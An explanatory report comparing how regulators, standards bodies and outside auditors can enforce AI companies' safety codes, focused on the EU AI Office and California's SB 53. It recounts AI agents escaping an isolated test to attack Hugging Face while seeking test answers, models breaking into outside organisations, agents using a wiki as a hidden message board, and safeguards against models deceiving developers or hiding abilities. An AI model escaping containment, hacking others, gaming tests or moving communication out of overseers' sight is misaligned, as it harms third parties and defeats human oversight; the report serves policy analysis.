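# Enforcing AI Company Safety Codes: Regulators, Standards Bodies and Third-Party Audits Compared

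## Safety codes and what it takes to enforce one

A safety code is a written set of safety commitments that an AI company has adopted or signed, alone, with other companies or under a law. Most codes cover frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Each law defines that group in its own way. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines frontier models and systems as those no more than a year behind the best available. The codes deal mainly with severe dangers: models that help someone make a biological or chemical weapon, models that carry out cyberattacks, and theft of the models themselves.

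A government regulator, a technical standards body and an outside auditor could each help hold a company to its safety code. They do different parts of the work, and the amount of work depends a good deal on the kind of code.

### Kinds of safety code

A safety framework is a code that a company writes for itself, setting out which model capabilities trigger which safeguards. An invented but typical clause might read: "If our tests show that a model can guide an untrained person through making a dangerous pathogen, we will not release it until our safeguards reliably block that help." The company picks the capability, designs the test and decides what "reliably" means. It can also rewrite the framework later, unless a law or contract prevents it.

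Companies also sign joint pledges. The British and South Korean governments announced the best-known one around an AI summit in Seoul, and the UK government published it in May 2024 as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Sixteen organisations signed at the start, including Amazon, Google and the Chinese developer Zhipu.ai, and others joined later. The signatories "commit not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they cannot keep its risks below set thresholds (*New voluntary commitments AI Seoul Summit*). Each company also committed to publish its own safety framework, so the joint promise depends on what each signatory writes. In a newer pledge, the White House accord of September 2026, six signatories agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, notes that the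 promises remain voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

An official code is tied to a law. A public body organises the drafting or approves the text, and following the code gives a company a recognised way to show that it meets a legal duty. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is an example. One of its commitments is that developers of the most capable models will adopt and implement an up-to-date safety and security framework. The kinds of code can overlap. Under California's SB 53, a company still designs its own safety practices but has to disclose them. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes this arrangement as trusting the companies while giving public bodies power to check their claims.

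Microsoft's draft code of conduct of September 2026 governs how a model acts, whereas a safety code governs how a company acts. *Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development* (Woollacott, 2026) describes the draft as principles for model behaviour.

### Five jobs

People often use "enforcement" to mean punishment. Punishment comes last, and it depends on four other jobs that somebody has to do first:

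1. Write a rule that an outsider can check.
2. Get access to the evidence, most of which sits inside the company.
3. Judge whether the company complied.
4. Publish the result.
5. Impose a consequence if the company did not comply.

The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, arrived at a similar list in *Code & conduct* (2024) after interviewing 17 practitioners and experts about an early law on audits of hiring software. It recommended clear definitions, standards for auditors, procedures for handing over data, meaningful measures of risk, results that lay readers can understand, and penalties large enough to matter. Auditors routinely named access as the greatest obstacle to their work.

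Enforcement depends heavily on how the rule is worded. Suppose a company's code says, "The company will carry out appropriate testing for dangerous capabilities before it releases a major new model." Two employees spend an afternoon asking a new model about pathogens and write a page of notes, and the company puts the model on sale the next morning.

An auditor who asks for the testing records will receive the page of notes. If she asks for more, the company can answer that the clause doesn't require it. She then has to decide whether an afternoon of testing was "appropriate", and an equally competent auditor could decide the opposite without either being wrong. The published result will be something like "the company carried out testing that it considers appropriate", which is true but uninformative. A regulator would struggle to fine the company, since its lawyers can argue that it interpreted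 "appropriate" reasonably.

Now suppose the clause reads: "Before anyone outside the company can use a new model, testers whom the company does not employ will have ten working days to try the fifty tasks in Annex A on the final version. If they succeed at more than five, the company will not release the model. The company will keep every transcript for three years." The auditor knows which records to ask for and can judge compliance mostly by counting. The auditor's published finding can be that the testers succeeded at nine tasks and the company released the model anyway on a given date. The company can then be penalized for that release.

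A test list this precise can miss dangers, though. A company could train its model to fail those fifty tasks and no others, or a danger could appear that nobody foresaw when writing the annex. Krywko observes in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them, so a test list can go stale within months. Brundage and colleagues worry about audits decaying into box-ticking, and they want auditors to be free to choose their own methods and to widen the scope when they find something odd. A sensible compromise is probably to fix the parts that need not change (who tests, when, with what access, and what follows from a bad result) and let a competent body revise the tasks. Singer and colleagues list the level of detail in company frameworks among the choices California faces in implementing its law.

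The Seoul pledge commits companies not to build or release a model if its risks are too high, which is about as strong a commitment as a developer could make. But each company sets the threshold at which it would deem a risk intolerable, according to a summary by the law firm Freshfields, and the company also assesses whether the remaining risk falls below it. A signatory could set a high threshold, judge its own model to be under it, and release a model that most outside experts would call dangerous, all without breaking the pledge. The White House accord is similarly loose. Its signatories are to "monitor the capabilities and alignment" of their models (alignment is roughly how well a model's behaviour matches what its developer intends), and Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that nobody announced a mechanism to enforce the accord.

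### Who normally does what

A regulator is a public body with legal power to demand information, order changes or impose penalties. A standards body is an organisation that writes agreed technical or management requirements but usually does not inspect or punish. A third-party audit is a check by an outside organisation of whether a company meets stated requirements, using non-public information. Their usual shares of the work look like this:

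| Job | Regulator | Standards body | Third-party audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write a checkable rule | Sometimes, within limits set by its law | Yes, its main work | No, the auditor needs a rule to check against |
| Get access to evidence | Yes, by legal demand | No | Yes, as far as a contract or a law allows |
| Judge compliance | Yes | Usually not | Yes, its main work |
| Publish the result | Sometimes | Usually not | Sometimes, often only if the company agrees |
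| Impose a consequence | Yes | Rarely | No, beyond refusing to give a good report |

Real institutions differ from the normal case described in the table. A regulator with few technical staff may have full legal power to demand documents but nobody who can understand them. Brundage and colleagues give this as one reason for wanting private auditors alongside governments.

Certification is a written statement by an outside body that a company, process or product meets a standard. Accreditation is official recognition that an auditor or certifier is competent to do its work. For example, a standards body might publish requirements for managing AI risk, a certifier might inspect a developer and issue a certificate, and an accreditation body might inspect the certifier. A reader who sees only the certificate is relying on all three bodies and on the standard's requirements being worthwhile.

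An audit covers more than an evaluation, which tests what a model can do or how it behaves and may form part of the audit. Testers might find that a model refuses 98 of 100 requests for help with a weapon. An auditor would also want to know whether the company tested the version it later sold, whether it had promised other tests and dropped them, and whether a manager overruled a bad result. Brundage and colleagues use "evaluation" more broadly, for the study of organisations as well as models, and reserve "verification" for confirming a particular claim, such as how much computing power went into training. They insist that auditors look at the whole company. A model that the developer uses only internally can still do harm, and thieves can steal one that has passed every behavioural test.

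Governments can combine these institutions. A legislature can create a presumption of conformity, a rule that a company following a recognised standard is treated as obeying the law unless shown otherwise. It can also order companies to hire auditors and give a regulator the power to act on what the auditors find. Brundage and colleagues present auditing as a complement to regulation that needs meaningful standards and strong incentives to comply with them. Microsoft, itself an AI developer, also supports a combination. Its *AI Safety Can’t Wait* (2026) calls for testing by the developer, assessment by qualified outsiders and, for the most advanced models, compulsory government testing before release.

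### Transparent and consequential outcomes

These arrangements can be compared by whether their outcomes are transparent and consequential. An outcome is transparent if outsiders can learn from it what was checked, what was found and what happened as a result. It is consequential if it restricts the company, makes it correct the fault, or leaves it worse off than if it had complied.

A law can require companies to audit their systems without requiring them to fix the problems the audits find. A New York City law requires employers who use automated hiring tools to commission a bias audit and publish the results. As the Ada Lovelace Institute points out, the law did not require them to stop using a tool that the audit found to be biased. A job applicant could read that finding and still be assessed by the tool. The institute calls audits necessary but not sufficient, essentially because a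 developer does not necessarily act on a bad report.

Conversely, suppose a regulator privately orders a developer to hold back a model until the developer has repaired a safeguard. The developer obeys, and neither side discloses the order. The order works, but other developers with the same fault do not learn of it, and the public cannot tell this regulator from one that does nothing.

Some cases fall between the two. The British and American governments each have an institute that tests models before release, and Brundage and colleagues report that this testing found safety problems that the developers then fixed. Those fixes are valuable, but whether the outcome counts as consequential depends on what would have happened if a developer had ignored the findings, which cooperative testing alone cannot show.

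If a developer skips a month of promised testing and earns an extra $50 million by releasing early, a $1 million fine still leaves it $49 million ahead. The developer may also expect to avoid being caught. On average, the breach loses money only if the fine multiplied by the chance of being caught exceeds the gain. With a one-in-four chance of detection, the fine in this example would have to exceed $200 million. The Ada Lovelace Institute says weak penalties can become a "cost of doing business", and expects some companies to wait and see whether a regulator enforces the rules before complying. An order that blocks a release avoids most of this calculation, but only if someone notices the breach in time.

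### When the evidence is confidential

Brundage and colleagues argue that safety codes cannot be enforced just by making companies publish everything and letting outsiders judge, because many of the details that matter are legitimately confidential and take an expert to interpret. A full account of how testers got weapon instructions out of a model would help anyone else who wanted them, so developers already withhold parts of their analysis of chemical and biological threats. Outsiders who test the ordinary product can also miss riskier systems, because some models are never released to the public and a few customers may get versions with fewer safeguards.

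When a company chooses to publish test results, it rarely gives the exact test conditions, and readers cannot tell whether it softened or left out a bad result.

An auditor with access to the confidential material can fill part of the gap. Brundage and colleagues propose that the public receive a summary or a redacted report, while the company's board, its executives and in some cases a regulator receive the full report. A redacted report can still meet the test of transparency, but a one-line statement that the auditor was satisfied would not. The report could state that testers spent ten days looking for ways around a safeguard and found two, and that the company delayed release by six weeks to close them, without explaining how either one worked.

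Third-party auditing requires the public to trust the auditor instead of the company. That is an improvement only if the auditor is competent, independent and free to examine whatever it chooses. Brundage and colleagues found that developers who gave outsiders access typically did so under private contracts and could substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the work. They propose, among other remedies, an accreditation programme and an "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw accreditation from firms that did poor work.

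They also grade audits on a four-level scale, by how much the auditor has to take on trust. The best practice as of early 2026 reaches only the lowest level, where the auditor relies heavily on information from the company. An auditor could rule out serious deception by the company only at the highest level, and the top two levels are not yet feasible.

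## A dedicated regulator: the EU AI Office

The AI Office is part of the European Commission, the EU's executive body. Since 2 August 2026 it has had the power to enforce the AI Act, a 2024 EU law, against companies that develop general-purpose AI models. National authorities enforce much of the rest of the Act, but the Commission handles these developers itself, as Cornelißen explains in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026). The Office also organised the drafting of the code that most of these developers signed. It can demand evidence, judge it and penalise a company, but it is weakest on publication.

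Articles 53 and 55 of the Act matter most here. Article 53 applies to nearly every developer of a general-purpose model. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), these companies must document their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training content. Article 55 adds duties for models with "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm. The law firm Wilson Sonsini lists these duties as evaluating the model, assessing and reducing its risks, reporting serious incidents and protecting it from attackers.

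For now, a model falls under Article 55 if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). Soder and Prović (2025), in *From Code to Compliance*, estimated that about 33 models exceeded this threshold. The code's drafters expected the duties to apply to 5 to 15 companies at any one time.

Article 55 doesn't specify how to assess or reduce risks. European standards bodies would normally supply that detail, but they can take years. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice provides it in the meantime. Thirteen scientists led the drafting, which took eleven months and involved more than 1,000 participants. Its transparency and copyright chapters correspond to Article 53, and its safety and security chapter to Article 55.

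### What a signatory writes and submits

A company that signs the safety chapter has to produce two main documents. The Safety and Security Framework resembles the frameworks that OpenAI and Anthropic had already written, though the chapter prescribes more of its content. The Model Report shows how the company applied its framework to one model.

Henry Papadatos, who commented on drafts of the code, describes the framework's contents in *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (AI Frontiers, 2025). The framework must cover four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm; cyberattacks; loss of control over a model; and harmful manipulation of people. The company must estimate how likely and how severe each harm is, whereas earlier company frameworks mostly compared test scores with a capability threshold. It must also define its risk tiers in advance, using measurable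 capabilities, and state which kinds of attacker its security should withstand.

The Office receives the Model Report when the model reaches the market or shortly afterwards, according to Soder and Prović. It may therefore not see a full account of the model's dangers until customers are already using it. The public receives only summaries of the two documents, with high-level descriptions of the risk assessment and safeguards.

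Signatories must also report serious incidents to the Office, including deaths, major cyberattacks and theft of a model. The first report is due within two to 15 days, depending on severity, and the company must keep reporting until it resolves the incident.

An outsider with access could check most of this fairly easily, including whether the company filed the report by the deadline. The acceptable level of risk is harder to check because the company still sets it. Papadatos contrasts this with aviation, where the US regulator accepts less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. A developer could write a lenient risk tier and stay within it, much as it could under the Seoul pledge, but an official now reads the tier and can ask the company to justify it under Article 55.

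Signatories of the code also promise to have "adequately qualified independent external evaluators", as well as their own staff, test their models. The sentence Papadatos quotes sounds unconditional, but Soder and Prović say external evaluation is required only "under specific circumstances". A company's signature therefore doesn't prove that outsiders tested all its models.

These evaluators also have a narrower job than auditors because they test only the model. The signatory has to arrange the evaluation, which could give it the same influence over the work that Brundage and colleagues found under private contracts.

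### What signing gains a company

Soares's *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (2026) reports that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed the code. xAI, which Soares calls X, signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign. The Act's duties apply to all of these companies, whether or not they signed.

Under Article 55(2), reproduced in myctrl.tools' *Article 55.2*, a developer "may rely on codes of practice" to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard, a technical standard with a special status in EU law, appears. Only the harmonised standard brings a presumption of conformity. A developer that uses neither has to show the Commission some other adequate way of complying. Commentators disagree about what a signatory gains in law. Papadatos wrote that companies following the code receive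 a presumption of conformity with Articles 53 and 55, but the wording of Article 55(2) does not support this.

If following the code created a presumption of conformity, the Office would need evidence that the company had not complied. Because it doesn't, the company offers its adherence to the code as evidence, which the Office may find insufficient. Under Article 56, as Springlex reproduces it, the Commission can assess whether a code is adequate and can also formally approve it, giving it "general validity" across the EU. That approval would give the code more standing, but Article 55(2) still reserves the presumption for harmonised standards.

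The Office therefore enforces the Act, not the code itself. A signatory that breaks a commitment in the code has not automatically broken the law, but it has lost its easiest way to show that it complied with the Act.

Signing still has considerable practical benefits. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) cites Commission guidelines under which signatories will receive more trust, while other developers can expect more requests for information and more detailed questions. The Commission must also take commitments under the code into account when it sets a fine. Presumably that would usually help the company, although the law does not guarantee a lower fine.

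### From a conversation to a fine

The Office prefers to begin with a technical compliance dialogue, in which its staff and a developer discuss how the developer assesses and reduces risk. The European Commission, in *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, calls these dialogues "a first tool of choice" and expects to intensify them. The dialogues began a year before the enforcement powers took effect. The Office can use its formal powers if dialogue isn't enough.

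The mildest formal power is a request for documents or information under Article 91. Each request must state its legal basis and purpose, the information required and a deadline, according to the European Commission's *Article 91*. The Scientific Panel, 60 independent experts who advise the Office, can ask the Commission to send a request.

Evidence can also reach the Office without going through the developer's management. Businesses that build products on a model can complain about breaches of Articles 53 to 55, and people who work with developers can use a confidential whistleblowing tool. Whistleblowers may be taking a large risk, though. Soder and Prović point out that the code only refers to the existing EU directive on whistleblowers, which probably would not protect employees in the United States, where several of the main signatories are based.

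If the documents aren't enough to determine whether a company complied, the Office can evaluate the model under Article 92, after consulting a board of member-state representatives. It can also evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after a warning from the Scientific Panel (ai-act-law.eu). The Commission may appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation and demand access to the model, including its source code. These experts answer to the Commission, unlike the evaluators that a developer arranges under the code.

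The Commission's power to order corrective measures has an odd gap. Under the European Commission's *Article 93*, it can directly require a company to comply with Article 53, or with Article 54, which covers representatives in the EU. The list omits Article 55. The Commission can require measures to reduce a systemic risk only after an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern". It could therefore rely on paperwork to order a company without a copyright policy to write one, but it would have to evaluate a model before ordering stronger safeguards against, for example, help with bioweapons.

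The Commission can also restrict a model's availability in the EU, withdraw it or recall it. Strangely, Article 93 requires only that these harsher measures be necessary and appropriate, not that they follow an evaluation. But the Commission would probably struggle to defend a recall in court without one.

Before any of these measures, the Office may open a structured dialogue with the company. If the company offers to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make that offer legally binding and close the matter. Christoph compares this with EU competition law, where companies often settle an investigation by promising to change their behaviour.

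Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, or €15 million if its turnover is below €500 million. Christoph puts the maximum for Google's parent, Alphabet, above €9 billion. Before imposing a fine, the Commission has to find that the company acted intentionally or negligently, send it the preliminary findings and hear its reply. The EU's Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

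A company can be fined without breaking any safety duty if it ignores a request for information, gives a false, incomplete or misleading answer, refuses access to a model, or disobeys a corrective measure. Christoph gives a lower ceiling for withholding information or access, 1% of turnover or €7.5 million, but the official text in the European Commission's *Article 101* sets the same ceiling, 3% of turnover or €15 million, for every ground. This is sensible, since a lower ceiling for withholding could let a company save money by hiding something serious.

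Papadatos doubts that the fines will deter much, because many frontier developers spend far more than they earn and could treat a fine as one more expense. Turnover is a poor measure of what an early release is worth to a company raising money on its prospects. Losing access to the European market would probably hurt more than a fine.

Companies have until 2 August 2027 to bring into compliance any models they put on the market before 2 August 2025. Wilson Sonsini advises developers to work out which of their models qualify for the delay. Frontier developers replace their models quickly, so the delay matters little for their newest ones.

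### August to December 2026

The Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after gaining its powers, as Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents developers, had found the earlier supervision "very cooperative". The requests went to more than 30 companies, according to Cornelißen, and covered safety, security, copyright and transparency.

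It is not clear how many of the requests went to the leading developers. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier indicated in September that most recipients were companies not yet in informal contact with the Office, and the Commission did not say whether OpenAI or Anthropic had received one. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told the Scientific Panel in October that the first requests had gone to providers of the most advanced models around the world, though she may have meant only the requests about safety.

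By then the Office had several incidents to deal with. Over the summer an OpenAI agent had escaped from a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and an Anthropic model had broken into three outside organisations during testing. In September OpenAI confirmed that its agents had also used a wiki in Graz, Austria, as a message board. Two days later the Commission acknowledged that OpenAI had filed an incident report about it. On 11 September Regnier said developers should "get their house in order" and warned that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases.

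OpenAI and Anthropic had handed over documents voluntarily, but the Office judged them insufficient and then sent both companies formal requests, according to Euronews reporting summarised in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). Virkkunen said the requests covered security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how people use the models. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) relays a more detailed account from November, in which the Commission asked how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed afterwards. The Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

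As of 6 December the Commission was still assessing the replies. It had taken no formal step against either company beyond these requests, so it had made no finding and imposed no fine. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that formal proceedings could open in December or January.

The Act's definition of a general-purpose model could stop the cases altogether. The text at artificialintelligenceact.eu excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they are put on the market. Both summer break-ins happened during tests, and lawyers have questioned whether the Act covers them. Bloomberg's sources suggest the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. The Commission's position would probably be stronger if the escaped agents ran on models already on the market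 in the EU, since the exemption covers only the period before release.

Papadatos identified this gap in 2025, noting that the code does not cover models used only inside a company. Under a narrow reading of the Act, the Office could do little about a dangerous experiment until the model went on sale. Its strongest sanction, forcing a company to withdraw a model from the European market, would not help either, because the model would not be on that market.

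The Office is also fairly small. Soares reports that it had 145 staff in July, of whom 34 worked on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety. Virkkunen gave similar figures in June and said that most of the safety unit had technical backgrounds (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*). If the 38 safety staff were divided among the 5 to 15 companies that the code's drafters had in mind, each company would have roughly three to eight, and those staff also have other work. The Commission has proposed 38 more posts for the Office, which depend on the EU's 2027 budget. Christoph cites a report by the research group Pour Demain that recommends at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

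The Office can borrow some expertise from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, which was testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra by September.

Political pressure could matter as much as staffing. When the Commission announced an €890 million fine against Google under a separate law on digital markets, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies. Nearly all the developers the Office would most need to confront are American.

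### The case for private dialogue

The Commission has good reasons to start with a private conversation. If a developer has misunderstood what a risk estimate should contain, an official can quickly explain it, whereas a formal evaluation requires consultation, access arrangements and outside experts. A company may also speak more frankly about a weakness when it isn't preparing for a fine. With so few staff, the Office could hardly fully investigate every doubtful paragraph in the Model Reports. Christoph thinks structured dialogues could produce real commitments without years of litigation.

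But outsiders have little way to tell whether the dialogues work. The Commission says they aim to improve how developers assess and reduce risk, without giving an example of a practice that changed. Companies might have delayed releases and repaired safeguards as a result, or they might have replied politely and changed nothing. Christoph warns that if the dialogues yield only vague assurances, developers will conclude that the Office is unwilling to confront them.

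The Act requires developers to report serious incidents "without undue delay". OpenAI's leadership reportedly knew about the Graz wiki incident weeks before the company confirmed it in public, but Regnier would not say when OpenAI's report had arrived. OpenAI complied if it reported promptly, but may have broken the law if it reported weeks late. Only the Office and OpenAI know the date, so rival developers cannot use the case to judge how much delay the Office tolerates.

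The autumn's events offer some support to both sides. OpenAI and Anthropic provided documents voluntarily, but these were not good enough, and the Office had to use its formal powers to get more. Dialogue probably works best when the company knows that a formal request will follow a poor answer.

Researchers and campaigners want the Office to use those powers more readily. An open letter that Uuk describes, whose supporters include the computer scientist Stuart Russell, urges the leaders of the EU's member states to ensure full enforcement, with the Commission following up its requests with evaluations, removal from the market and fines. The letter also objects that the most demanding duties depend on developers' own declarations, and calls for the EU to build the capacity to check claims about computing power and test results. This objection is especially serious for dialogue, because officials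 who rely on talking to a company mostly learn what it chooses to tell them.

The Office could publish outcomes and leave out dangerous details, as a redacted audit report does. It could announce that it had questioned a developer about containment, that the developer had promised to isolate its test systems by a certain date, and whether the developer had kept that promise. Some companies would become more guarded if they expected such a notice, but the loss of candor would be small for an incident that has already made headlines.

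The Commission did something similar under the Digital Services Act. Within months of gaining powers over large online platforms, it opened public proceedings against X, and later against TikTok, AliExpress and Meta. None of those early cases led to a fine in the first year. Christoph nevertheless believes platforms began to take the law more seriously once the Commission started asking questions and publishing preliminary findings.

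Formal proceedings against OpenAI or Anthropic would not guarantee the same openness. Article 101 requires the Commission to send its preliminary findings to the company and to inform the board of member-state representatives about fines "as appropriate". The article does not itself require the Commission to publish the findings or the information it gives the board.

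## An attorney general as enforcer: California's SB 53

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, enforces safety codes but cannot fine a developer himself. He has to sue the developer and persuade a judge, which can take years, whereas the European Commission can fine a company by its own decision. But a lawsuit is normally public from the day it is filed.

The Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, followed a bolder bill, SB 1047, which sought to establish a regulatory framework for the largest models (Assembly Privacy Committee, 2025). Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024 and signed SB 53 a year later. The law took effect in January 2026.

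### From company policy to legal duty

SB 53 applies to developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Its heaviest duties fall on "large" frontier developers, which together with their affiliates have annual revenue above $500 million.

SB 53 requires a large developer to write, publish and follow a safety framework. The framework has to describe how the company sets capability thresholds, chooses safeguards, uses outside assessors and protects unreleased models from theft. It also has to cover models that the company uses only internally, which the EU's code leaves out. The law lets the company decide what to do on each of these points. It addresses catastrophic risks, roughly those in which a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy more than $1 billion of property.

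The main change under SB 53 is that companies must follow their own frameworks. A company that promised reliable safeguards against help with pathogens, then released a model with safeguards it knew were failing, would now be breaking the law, where before it risked mainly embarrassment. The company can still rewrite its framework, but it must publish any material change, with its reasons, within 30 days. Apparently, then, it could weaken a promise, release a model the next day and explain the change a month later.

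SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about compliance with the framework. It exempts statements that a company made in good faith and that were reasonable in the circumstances. The other main duties have these deadlines:

| Duty | Deadline | Recipient |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a transparency report on a new model | At or before release | The public |
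| Summarise assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule | Office of Emergency Services |
| Report a critical safety incident | 15 days after discovering it | Office of Emergency Services |
| Report an incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | An appropriate authority, such as the police |

Under SB 53, California's Office of Emergency Services, which normally coordinates disaster response, collects incident reports from developers and the public. From 2027 it must also publish an anonymised annual summary. It can pass reports to other state agencies but cannot penalise developers. Only the attorney general can sue for penalties, which depend on the severity of the violation and cannot exceed $1 million per violation.

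The maximum penalty of $1 million per violation is less than 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue, while an EU fine can reach 3%. Even if it was certain to be caught, a company that gained $50 million by releasing a model early would lose money only if the state proved more than 50 violations. The official finding that the company had broken its word would probably matter more than the fine.

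SB 53 also protects employees who work on these risks from retaliation if they report a serious danger. Several leading developers are based in California, so this protection may be more useful to their staff than the EU's whistleblower directive.

### The first test: GPT-5.3-Codex

In early February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said it was the first model to reach the "high" category for cybersecurity risk in the Preparedness Framework, the company's safety framework. The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, then accused OpenAI of releasing the model without safeguards that the framework required, as Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*. These safeguards are meant to stop a model from deceiving its developers, sabotaging safety research or hiding its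 abilities.

OpenAI and the Midas Project disagreed about when the framework required the safeguards. The Midas Project thought a high cybersecurity risk was enough. OpenAI said they were needed only when that risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over extended periods. OpenAI had used this phrase in the model's safety report. It conceded that the framework was "ambiguous" and said the report was meant to clarify it.

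Such a dispute could arise over a sentence like this invented one: "Extra safeguards apply to models with high cyber capability and long-range autonomy." This could mean models with either ability or only models with both. GPT-5.3-Codex would need the safeguards under the first reading, but under the second it would need them only if it also had long-range autonomy.

OpenAI said the model had not shown such autonomy, but it has no definitive test for this. It relied on substitute tests and the judgement of its own experts, including its Safety Advisory Group. The Midas Project replied that an earlier, less capable OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. In court, the state would normally have to prove its case, which would be difficult without an accepted test of autonomy.

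The Midas Project also argued that OpenAI should have clarified the rule before releasing the model. This criticism seems fair, because OpenAI wrote the framework, knew the model had reached a new risk category, and could easily have amended the framework under SB 53. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, didn't think the rule was ambiguous.

If ambiguity is a good defence, developers have a reason to write vaguely. SB 53's good-faith exemption covers statements but not a failure to follow the framework. A court might also borrow a rule from contract law and read unclear wording against the developer that drafted it. But a safety framework isn't a contract, and a developer could reasonably object to a penalty for breaking a rule it had honestly understood differently.

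The attorney general's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws, but would not confirm or deny that it was investigating. Prosecutors often stay silent to avoid harming a company they may later clear. Here, though, the accusation and OpenAI's defence were both public, and outsiders could not tell whether any official had examined the tests. Other developers received no guidance on how the state would interpret similar wording in their frameworks.

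### From the Hugging Face attack to a lawsuit

The state moved more openly after the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026. OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of experimental models in an environment that was supposed to be isolated from the internet. Its agents, AI systems that carry out tasks with little human direction, got out and attacked the platform for about two and a half days. Hugging Face concluded that the agents were looking for the test's answers. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that about 700 agents were involved and that they accessed five customer datasets. OpenAI says it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it days later.

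OpenAI disclosed the incident on 21 July. On 3 August, the attorneys general of 15 other states sent it a joint letter (Iowa Attorney General, 2026). They asked it to preserve eleven categories of evidence, including records of earlier intrusions and of staff concerns about testing. They also demanded protection for whistleblowers and asked OpenAI to stop tests that prompt its models to attempt advanced attacks until it could show that it could run them safely.

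The letter could not force OpenAI to stop testing. It cited consumer-protection and data-privacy laws that OpenAI "may have violated", and warned that a court could punish the company if it failed to preserve evidence. California did not sign, but Bonta later said his office had been engaged with the incident from the start.

Later that month OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53 before it passed, asked California to strengthen the law (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). On 26 August OpenAI published a report acknowledging that its models had bypassed the controls meant to isolate them. The company also promised more isolated test environments, tighter limits on internet access and more monitoring.

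Bonta announced a formal investigation in early September. He already had some unusual influence over OpenAI. According to a Politico report relayed in Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), he cleared the company's corporate restructuring in 2025 after signing a binding agreement with it that included security commitments, such as an internal committee to review the safety and security of each model. The agreement is effectively a safety code that applies only to OpenAI.

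On 30 September, Bonta served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena, a legal demand for evidence (California Attorney General, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). According to Bonta, OpenAI supplied mostly public information, its own blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. He sued on 16 November.

In the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the California Attorney General accuses OpenAI of refusing to give details of all the incidents it knew about. The complaint also says OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents, according to Xinhua. If these figures are right, the public knew of at most about a third of the incidents before the state began asking questions.

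OpenAI denies being secretive. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told the Associated Press that it had made an "extensive and transparent effort" since July, including technical and independent reports (Boone, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, 2026). Pusateri also complained that the suit singles OpenAI out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. He has a point about the other labs. On 12 November four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and two SpaceX companies, and the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) lists unauthorised acts by Anthropic's models as well as OpenAI's. But other developers' failures would not excuse OpenAI for misleading the public about its own testing.

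No court has yet ruled on the state's allegations. The changes that OpenAI announced in August came before the subpoena and the lawsuit, so neither could have caused them. Fear of an investigation, public anger or the company's own alarm may have encouraged them.

### The laws California chose

The title page of the state's complaint cites the Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and California's public nuisance law, both far older than modern AI. The title page does not cite SB 53, and the state seeks its penalties under the Unfair Competition Law.

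SB 53 could still enter the case indirectly, because breaking another statute can count as an "unlawful" practice under the Unfair Competition Law. The alleged facts fit SB 53 rather well, since a large developer violates it by failing to do what its own framework requires. The California Attorney General accuses OpenAI of failing to comply with its internal policies. Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026), an AI-assisted summary of the complaint, reports the more specific allegation that OpenAI did not put in place the continuous monitoring its Preparedness Framework called for.

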